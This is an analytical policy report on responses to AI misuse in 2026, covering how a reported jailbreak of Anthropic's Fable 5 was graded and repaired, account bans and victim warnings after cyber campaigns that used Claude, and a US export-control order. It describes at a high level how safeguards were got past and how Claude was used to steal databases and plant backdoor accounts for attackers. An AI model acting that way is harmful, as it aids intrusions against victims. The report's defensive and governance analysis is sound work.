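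The comparison, however, covers only the flaws that the researchers happened to use, which Anthropic itself calls relatively simple. The technique might also work on harder flaws that no other public model can find, and then its capability gain would not be zero. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison doesn't test this claim. Testing it would require running the technique on those harder flaws. The omission matters more under the zero-gain rule, because a zero on the first axis means that nobody has to score the other three.

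Moussouris would probably think this too suspicious. Willison (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that Fable 5 was "working as intended" for defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she says it isn't paying her, and she signed an open letter against the government's order. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Her account is useful evidence of what the researchers did, but it can't show what else the technique might have unlocked.

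### The repair and its price

The classifier Anthropic trained in response blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But that many attempts would be conspicuous in the provider's logs. The 99% also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to variations designed to avoid the classifier.

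The drawback is more false alarms for programmers. Over-blocking also affects research. Resilient Cyber's article reports that a request to Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks triggered a classifier, and Opus 4.8 took over.

Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was right about the harm to defenders. Anthropic later moved some way towards her position with its next version, Fable 5.1, which it says lets users look for flaws in source code while still blocking other risky work. If the Amazon researchers had tested Fable 5.1, part of what they found might not have counted as a jailbreak.

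Anthropic's reasoning implies that the finding was harmless enough to leave alone. The company presumably repaired the safeguard mainly because the government was worried, and the repair inconvenienced programmers with harmless requests.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards, both old and new, and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Since the Amazon researchers had got past the old ones, CAISI's reported praise is little evidence that the repair works. Some accounts nonetheless present it as a verdict on the repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applies the phrase to the new safeguards, and Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, though Anthropic's statement doesn't mention CAISI checking it.

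OpenAI has a reasonable repair routine to follow. It reproduces the reported jailbreak, adds a mitigation, and tests again. It also keeps old jailbreaks and tries them on new models, because a later change can make them work again. A provider should also count the harmless requests blocked before and after the repair, to see whether the repair blocks more of them, and search its stored traffic for anyone who used the technique before the report arrived.

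The order of these steps should depend on severity. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic plans to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A broad block is justified for jailbreaks this severe, even if it inconveniences thousands of programmers for a day. For a minor jailbreak, the provider can take time to build a more precise classifier, or decide that a repair isn't worthwhile.

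### Who should decide the grade

A provider is best placed to grade a jailbreak quickly, because it has the model, the logs and the people who built the safeguards. It also has the most to gain from a low grade. When Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models, its best product had been off the market for more than two weeks because of the finding. The rule against lowering a calculated grade gives little protection, because the company itself scores capability gain, which is the judgement that matters most.

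Governments can also misjudge how serious a jailbreak is. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Officials who receive a report like Amazon's should ask for enough detail to reproduce the result, and have technical staff try the same task on weaker models before deciding how serious it is.

Companies also measure different things. OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak unlocks behaviour that its policies forbid. It then measures how much skill the model loses, since a jailbreak can make a model worse at the task. Anthropic starts from what attackers can already do without the jailbreak. A technique that extracts a forbidden but widely available exploit could therefore meet OpenAI's first criterion and still be rated CJS-0. Among other scales, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks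 from 0 to 10, and the security organisation OWASP is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI weaknesses.

Resilient Cyber warns that regulators and companies could end up translating between incompatible scales. It argues that an independent body, preferably OWASP, should take over the work, because a scale that model developers own will lack credibility. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in that outcome, but the objection is sound.

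The article also draws a lesson from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS score, even though the score doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach. The CJS scale has a similar weakness, because none of its four axes records whether attackers are already using a jailbreak.

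Resilient Cyber also complains that the draft ignores what the jailbroken model can reach, such as a customer service chat or a company's live systems. That access matters a lot to a company that deploys a model, but less for deliberate attacks, because attackers connect the model to their own tools.

With a shared scale, both sides of the dispute in June would have known which test to run. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself, because officials could still have rejected Anthropic's score for capability gain. A shared scale would be even more useful to governments abroad. A ministry in Paris that hears of a jailbreak in an American model usually can't see the technique, because publishing it would help attackers, so the ministry has to rely on someone else's grade.

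For serious or disputed findings, the provider should probably give a provisional grade within hours, and an outside tester should repeat the comparison. AISI and CAISI have both tested Fable 5's safeguards and could do this. A foreign government would have more reason to trust a grade that both had confirmed than one confirmed by CAISI alone, since CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order.

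## Banning accounts, warning victims and sharing evidence

Repairing a safeguard does not deal with the people who have already got past it. When monitoring detects a possible attack, the provider has to work out whether it is real and who else is involved. It then has to decide whom to tell and when to cut off the attackers, who keep working until then.

### Confirming an attack and finding linked accounts

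An investigator starts with the flagged conversation and looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the user's explanation, such as stolen files that belong to a real company. A hasty ban can interrupt an authorised test, but a real attacker can continue the attack while the investigator checks.

Outside evidence can help settle the question. In its October 2025 phishing case, OpenAI found that at least one ChatGPT account used an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Outside tips can also start an investigation, as when the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to discover a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A hacked company could supply the same kind of lead if the provider has someone to receive it.

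Investigators also have to decide which alarms to check first. In Guru and colleagues' sample of 832 banned accounts, the 54 that used Claude to move through a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This supports checking for live intrusions first, although the comparison is partly circular because the score already includes the harm an account did or could do.

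The investigator then searches for other accounts that share an email address, a payment card, a server or a victim's name. Banning one account out of ten achieves little and warns the people behind the other nine. Linking accounts too loosely is also a mistake, since a reseller's pool can carry requests from both spies and students. A weak link can justify a closer look at an account, but not a ban. In June, OpenAI found that an X account from one Chinese propaganda campaign had posted images also used in an earlier one, but judged that this was not enough to prove a connection.

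### Banning at once or watching for longer

An immediate ban stops the model from helping, but it also alerts the attackers, who may switch to accounts the provider hasn't found. Watching for longer can reveal more accounts and victims, but the provider's model keeps helping the attack in the meantime. In one example from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a victim's database, according to Anthropic. An extra day of watching would have been long enough for several such thefts.

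Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them instead of waiting to close them all at once. That seems right when attackers are already inside victims' networks. Leaving accounts open to watch the attackers is easier to justify while they are still choosing targets, as long as the provider sets a deadline and steps in if they move on to a live system. A provider could also leave the account open and block only the dangerous requests, though skilled attackers would probably notice.

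A stolen key needs a different response because its owner is also a victim. Closing the owner's whole account could disable a legitimate service, such as a hotel's booking assistant, and the thief might still have other keys. GTG-50020, a criminal group that attacked AI companies, automatically switched to a victim's keys as soon as it obtained them.

Cancelling the key and contacting the owner is fairer, but it may not be enough. Anthropic describes a group that lured people with discounted AI access and installed software that kept stealing their logins even after they reset them. Those victims had to remove the software from their computers before a new login would be safe.

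### Warning victims

Banning an attacker's account does not remove the attacker's access to the victim's systems. In the database example, Claude created a new user account that would let the attackers back in, and Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 passed its access on to other teams. The hacktivist GTG-50029 tampered with a victim's backups, so restoring them would have infected the system again. These victims urgently needed to know what the attackers had changed.

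A provider can often use its logs to tell victims what the attackers did, such as which passwords they tested. But the logs also contain results that the model made up, so the provider has to choose between an early warning that may contain mistakes and a later, more reliable one. An early warning that marks the doubtful parts is usually better, because a company can quickly check details such as whether a suspicious user account exists.

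Victims may also ignore the warning. A small firm in Portugal that gets an unexpected email from an American AI company about hackers could easily take it for a scam. A national response team can vouch for the message, but this adds some delay. The warning doesn't have to include the attacker's conversations, so sending it probably raises fewer legal problems than giving those conversations to a foreign court.

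Anthropic says it notified organisations affected by GTG-1002 "as appropriate". It doesn't say how many of the roughly 30 targets it warned, or how soon. Not warning a target that the attackers scanned but never entered may be reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how Anthropic decided which targets to warn.

### Telling authorities and other companies

Police can make arrests, and intelligence agencies can combine a provider's evidence with their own. Google says it works with law enforcement "when appropriate", and Anthropic uses similar wording, which leaves each company to decide when to share evidence. Sharing readily may worry foreign customers who don't want an American agency to learn about their security problems, but if a company rarely shares, attackers are free to carry on elsewhere.

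Other AI providers also need the evidence. Google found that UNC5673, a group it links to China, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If only one of the three companies banned the group, it could keep using its accounts with the other two. If the first company to notice the misuse shared the server addresses and account details, the others could search their own logs for them.

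Companies have several channels for this, though most are poorly suited to an attack in progress:

- Published reports reach everyone, including the attackers, and often come out months later. Martin notes that Anthropic's September report includes technical indicators, such as attackers' server addresses, while OpenAI's comparable reporting does not.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 for members to share information about threats and weaknesses.
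- Google also works with the Coalition for Secure AI, but describes this mainly as help with testing and improving its defences.
- Guru and colleagues contributed results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches and are discussing changes to the ATT&CK list with MITRE. This helps companies describe attacks in the same terms, but it is slow.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If every company copied Anthropic's bans, an honest security tester banned by mistake could lose access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on the same day. A company that receives a shared name should therefore investigate before banning the account.

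Chinese providers probably take no part in most of this exchange. Anthropic accuses several of them of fraud, so it is unlikely to send them confidential evidence about attackers. Someone banned by all three American companies could open an account with Alibaba, which might know nothing about the earlier attacks.

The provider also uses what it has learned to improve its detection. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The provider must decide how broad to make a new rule. A narrow rule that flags one group's servers will rarely affect honest users, but the group can rent new servers. Flagging all rapid, automated security testing will also catch imitators, along with many legitimate testers.

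### How long attackers kept their access

Anthropic gives enough dates for a partial timeline of its response to GTG-1002.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The attackers start using Claude | Anthropic gives no start date |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects the campaign and starts investigating | Stated |
| The following ten days | Anthropic maps the campaign, bans accounts as it finds them, notifies victims and works with authorities | Stated |
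| Late September 2025 | This phase of the response ends | Inferred from the two rows above |
| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its report | Stated |

Anthropic's report omits the most important interval, from the first attack to detection. The campaign lasted at least several days, because Claude kept track of the work across sessions that spanned that long, but some of those days may have come after detection. The ten days are an upper limit on how long the known accounts kept access after detection, if Anthropic found them all in that time, and some probably lost access on the first day.

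Anthropic's September 2026 report gives durations for some later groups, but they measure different things.

| Group | Known period of activity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | About three weeks of attacks with one stolen key | Stated |
| GTG-50029, the hacktivist | A month on stolen keys | Stated |
| GTG-50020 | About four days attacking some thirty AI companies | Stated, but the group was active before this |
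| GTG-10007, the group in Changsha | At least a month | Inferred from one workflow's output over a month |
| GTG-20006, the Russian group | At least several days | Inferred from the time it spent studying a drone's vision system |

Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed each group, or whether the three weeks and the month ended because of a ban, so these figures can't show whether its response has become faster since GTG-1002. They do suggest that stolen keys can keep working for weeks.

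Weeks are a long time compared with the attacks. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates took full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban one day after the attack began would have come about 21 hours too late to prevent this.

### Why a ban is often temporary

Some attackers prepare for bans. Google observed UNC6201, another group it links to China, trying to use a script that registers paid AI accounts and immediately cancels them, which would give it disposable accounts. The operators of the Android spyware PROMPTSPY can replace its Gemini key remotely, without reinstalling the program. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a probable Russian propaganda operation had returned.

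Attackers also keep their own records. Claude wrote structured notes on GTG-1002's progress, which let operators resume after an interruption or hand the work to a colleague. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Such notes would probably work with a new account or another company's model, so a ban does not necessarily force attackers to start over. Banned attackers can also change providers, as Zhipu's researchers did when one company's safeguards interfered with their work.

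Once a provider bans attackers, it can no longer see what they do, including with other models. It also can't arrest them or search their computers. A ban can still help a lot if it interrupts a theft or forces the attackers to use a weaker model, but it helps much less if they have already copied the data and have many spare accounts.

### What the companies publish about enforcement

| Provider | Case reports | Total bans | Detection times | Wrongful bans |
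|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed, with technical indicators in the latest report | Yes, for all violations together | No | Only appeals and reversals, for all violations together |
| OpenAI | Regular, but mostly on propaganda in 2026 | No, only a count of networks | No | No |
| Google | Regular, on Gemini and other models | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese providers of closed models | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

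For OpenAI and Google, the table covers threat reports. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A network can be one person or thousands of accounts, and the total includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking. Since then, OpenAI has reported only individual cases, most recently in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers two propaganda operations.

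Anthropic's totals are more informative, but the company doesn't say how many of the bans were for cyber misuse. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or a few resellers with huge numbers of fake accounts.

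The appeals are also hard to interpret. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. The figure for the previous six months was about 3%. Most banned users never appeal. If Anthropic had wrongly banned them at the same rate as those who appealed, it would have made about 1.2 million mistakes. The real number is probably far lower, because a reseller has little reason to appeal for each of its fake accounts. An outsider can't estimate it much more closely from these figures, or tell how often Anthropic bans honest security testers.

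### Should reporting be compulsory?

Publishing a case can bring a company bad press. Martin reports that David Agranovich warned, for this reason, that companies will stop publishing cases unless somebody rewards or requires disclosure. Governments could reward it, for example by preferring to buy AI services from companies that disclose cases. They could also require disclosure from every company, so that those that disclose don't stand out.

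Child protection offers a partial model. US law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house. Anthropic publishes how many reports it makes and how it found the material. It made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, including 12,614 from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. It publishes nothing this specific about hacking, although hacking is harder to count because the same commands can be legal or criminal.

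Voluntary promises have so far been too vague to fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published plans for managing severe AI risks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often left outsiders unable to tell whether a company had kept its word. The study judged only written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. According to the paper, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own plan. Such a law may encourage companies to promise less, whereas a reporting duty would set the same minimum for all of them.

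The most serious objection to a reporting duty is that a provider might look less hard for misuse, because it has to report only what it finds. A regulator could counter this by hiring testers to run simulated attacks from ordinary accounts and record how many the provider catches.

A duty to report could also overwhelm officials with trivial cases, since Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in six months. Limiting the duty to confirmed intrusions and serious attempts would remove nearly all of these cases. Attackers could learn how to avoid detection from detailed public reports, so the details should go to the authorities in confidence, with only totals published. But confidential reports to the US government would not reassure a customer in Berlin. The law could reduce that problem by excluding customers' conversations from the reports and requiring the provider to warn foreign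 victims directly. It still wouldn't cover providers outside the United States unless their own governments or the countries where they sell imposed a similar duty.

On balance, the case for a narrow duty is strong, because providers already collect most of the necessary information when they investigate, and victims have no other way to get some of it.

### The figures an outsider would need

Five figures, published every six months for cyber misuse alone, would make it possible to judge a provider's enforcement.

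| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Confirmed operations, and the number of accounts in each | A reseller with 1,000 accounts doesn't look like 1,000 attackers |
| Typical and longest times from first harmful request to detection, and from detection to the last linked ban | Slow detection and slow enforcement need different remedies |
| Share of known victims warned, and the typical delay | Victims may still have an intruder after the ban |
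| Share of a random sample of bans that an outside reviewer finds mistaken | The sample includes people who never appealed |
| Share of simulated attacks that the provider catches | It gives some idea of how much the provider misses |

The last figure, the detection rate, matters most for comparing companies. Suppose one provider reports 100 operations and catches 90% of simulated attacks, while another reports 20 and catches 15%. Dividing reported operations by the detection rate gives estimated totals of about 111 and 133, so the second provider probably has more attackers and is missing most of them. These estimates are rough because real attackers may be easier or harder to catch than hired testers. But a count of bans alone is more misleading, because it can make the less careful company look safer.

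## What the developer's own government can order

A provider can decide how serious a jailbreak is and when to ban an account, but its home government can overrule it, forbid it to serve certain customers, and punish it for disobeying. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to block foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

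### Eighteen days in June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic shuts both down worldwide |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
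| 26 June | The department exempts listed organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic puts Fable 5 back on sale |

The executive order of 2 June had instead created a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and it disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Anthropic had already cooperated in much this way. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

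Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Officials had learned of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it gave access without one.

For this purpose, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

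The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. The order also affected OpenAI, although it didn't name the company. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI offered a preview only to partners the government had approved.

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, came with a list of organisations that could receive Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable for another four days.

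### What Anthropic agreed to

The public record doesn't show exactly what Anthropic had to promise. Lutnick wrote that it had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he didn't elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained the new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak. In its announcement of 30 June it also made four broader commitments, some of which continue work it was already doing:

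- Selected government agencies get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and lets it test the repairs. It also shares its threat reports before publication and takes part in a clearing house for software flaws that the executive order created.
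- Anthropic sets aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- Anthropic works with the government and its competitors on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

None of this gives the US government a formal veto over a release, but a company that has just lost its best product for 18 days is unlikely to ignore an official who objects to the next one. The commitment to share information also means that the US government may now learn of an attack on a French ministry before the French government does. Anthropic made no matching promise to foreign governments in the announcement.

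### The two legal grounds

US export law mostly works through published lists of goods, software and technology that need a licence for certain destinations. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. This is faster because the government doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and that broader public rules often follow.

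One of the two powers Lutnick cited comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The other is a military-intelligence rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the risk real on the public evidence, given what these models can reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person in every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

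The risk of diversion doesn't explain why the order stopped at nationality, though the government could cite it. Spies use false identities and proxy networks, so any foreign account might be a front for Beijing or Moscow, but so might any American account, since a thief with an American company's key would look American.

### When does using a model count as an export?

The harder legal problem is whether a foreign customer who uses Claude receives an export. An export usually means sending something out of the country, such as a machine or a file. US law also calls it a "deemed export" when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. If an engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague the design of a controlled chip, the law can treat that as an export to China.

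Someone who uses Claude receives only text, not the model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies widely relied on and which were still on its website in June. This position applied only if the foreign user could not download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

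Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the government might have been controlling. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, possibly including some needed to repair the safeguards.

The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include certain tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify, but a poem or a tax calculation wouldn't, so this theory supports blocking certain answers much better than blocking every conversation. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers might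 help develop, as Harvard Law Review points out.

The best argument for controlling access itself is distillation, which lets a user acquire part of the technology from the model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs object code, which they mostly can't. An expert can work back from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't turn a chat into a release of technology. The comparison isn't perfect, because according to Anthropic, Chinese developers have already distilled Claude on a large scale. But large-scale distillation would justify limits on bulk collection more easily than a ban on use by a lawyer in Montreal.

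Congress was already considering whether to close this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign persons who reach a controlled item over a network. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it went to the Senate's banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. CongressDocket's tracking page for the bill, also titled *Remote Access Security Act*, listed no further action as of June. Unless the Senate passes the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

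Critics of the order take the bill as evidence that the department lacked the power. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about a power that already exists. The bill's Senate sponsors said only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Even if the bill became law, it wouldn't restrict any model until the department decided which models and users needed a licence.

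### A lawsuit without a ruling

A court could have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. It had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint that the shutdown "sidelines its engineers" and erodes the company's ability to survive.

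Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to block it while the case went on. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government restrictions.

The government lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was legal. Lifting it probably removed most of Legion's case, since courts are reluctant to judge an order that no longer applies. Without a ruling, the department could send a similar letter at any time, and the company that received it would have to decide quickly whether to obey or risk prosecution.

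### The government's case

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order, which Rozenshtein summarises. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that Fable's safeguards could fail, and the result amounted to a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks presents the order as a last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety.

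Some of this is persuasive. Chinese and Russian state groups had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies, and Fable 5 was built on a much stronger model than the one GTG-1002 used. An official who believes that a jailbreak gives those groups use of such a model can't wait months for a public rule. Anthropic also had an obvious financial reason to keep selling.

The account is weaker on whether the company had a fair chance to respond. According to a person close to Anthropic, the government first contacted the company about the problem on the Friday of the order. If so, Anthropic had less than a day to check a claim it had received only orally. It disputed the severity of the problem, and its later tests supported its view of the examples in the report, since weaker models found the same flaws.

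### Objections to the order

The easiest objection to the order is its **breadth**. The stated fear was military intelligence in a few countries, but the order also shut out Canada and Britain, and in practice Americans as well. Anthropic already refused to sell to China and Russia, so the new ban mainly affected customers in countries that weren't part of the stated fear.

**Secrecy** made the problem harder to fix. The government didn't publish the letter, and most people learned its contents only when journalists obtained copies. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited laws but didn't otherwise explain why the restrictions were necessary. A company that doesn't know what worries the government can't easily address it, and its competitors can't tell whether their own models have the same defect. The government has good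 reason to hide a working jailbreak, but that wouldn't justify withholding the legal basis for the order or the conditions for lifting it.

**Singling out one company** raised suspicions about the administration's motive. The administration reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability, and it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. A federal judge later called the Pentagon's measures illegal and baseless, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That ruling concerned a different department and a different law, so it doesn't show why Lutnick acted. Officials also pressed OpenAI over GPT-5.6, which suggests that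 they had some concern about strong models in general. But they threatened Anthropic with prosecution, whereas they made a request of OpenAI, whose launch was delayed.

The order also hurt defenders. About 200 firms had access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing in early June, and AISI's testers were looking for the same weaknesses that worried Washington. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Attackers using older Claude models, GPT-5.5 or downloaded weights were unaffected. Over its 18 days, the order probably delayed the search for flaws more than it delayed attacks, though nobody has measured either effect.

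### The November rule on chips

The Commerce Department made a much more detailed rule on remote access in November 2026, but it concerns computer chips. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could get around this by renting the same chips in data centres abroad, because under the old opinions renting computing power wasn't an export.

The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a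 measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above this level have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule doesn't stop a Chinese company, or anyone else, from sending prompts to a finished model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as access to chips and servers through data centres in third countries. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on remote use but doesn't entirely overturn it. A provider that ran a model for a Chinese customer on thousands of chips might have to ask whether it was supplying computing power "for" that company. A hacker would use far too little computing to raise that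 question, since even taking over AISI's hardest simulated network needs a trivial amount compared with what 760 chips can supply.

The rule also formally deleted an entry for AI model weights from the export control list. The Biden administration had created the entry in a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration announced that May it wouldn't enforce. No general rule on access to AI models appears to have followed the June order, so the department's only attempt to control the use of a closed model remains a pair of letters to one company.

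### China limits transfers and leaves access open

China's government has considered similar limits. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks included unreleased models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Officials discussed both closed and open models. The government might have limited only future models, or none, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

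On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed different rules, which would control exports of 23 AI technologies but not access through an API, a website, an app or other online software. The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The draft would therefore apply when a Chinese company installs a controlled model on servers in Brazil, but not when a Brazilian customer uses the model on servers in China. A Chinese company that installs the model abroad on its own cloud may get a licence automatically.

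According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), large-model technology can meet the draft's tests in several ways:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain assessments, which the ministries haven't identified.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is above the size threshold. But the controls don't cover technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would get simplified licensing.

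Since the day the draft came out, companies have had to register some transfers, including licences for overseas use. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon registered such transfers for models they release openly and license abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version.

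The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft is poorly designed for that purpose because it leaves API access open, and a foreign attacker can use a closed Chinese model through an API without moving any technology out of China. The draft makes more sense as industrial policy. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

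The US order restricted the use of two models even though their weights were not being transferred. China's draft restricts transfers of technology but lets foreigners keep using it, so foreign customers of Chinese services are safer from a sudden cut-off under this draft than Anthropic's were in June. They may not stay safer, because officials discussed limits on access in the July talks and could return to them.

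### What a workable order would need

One can reject the June order and still support some government power of this kind. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate the security risks of advanced models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

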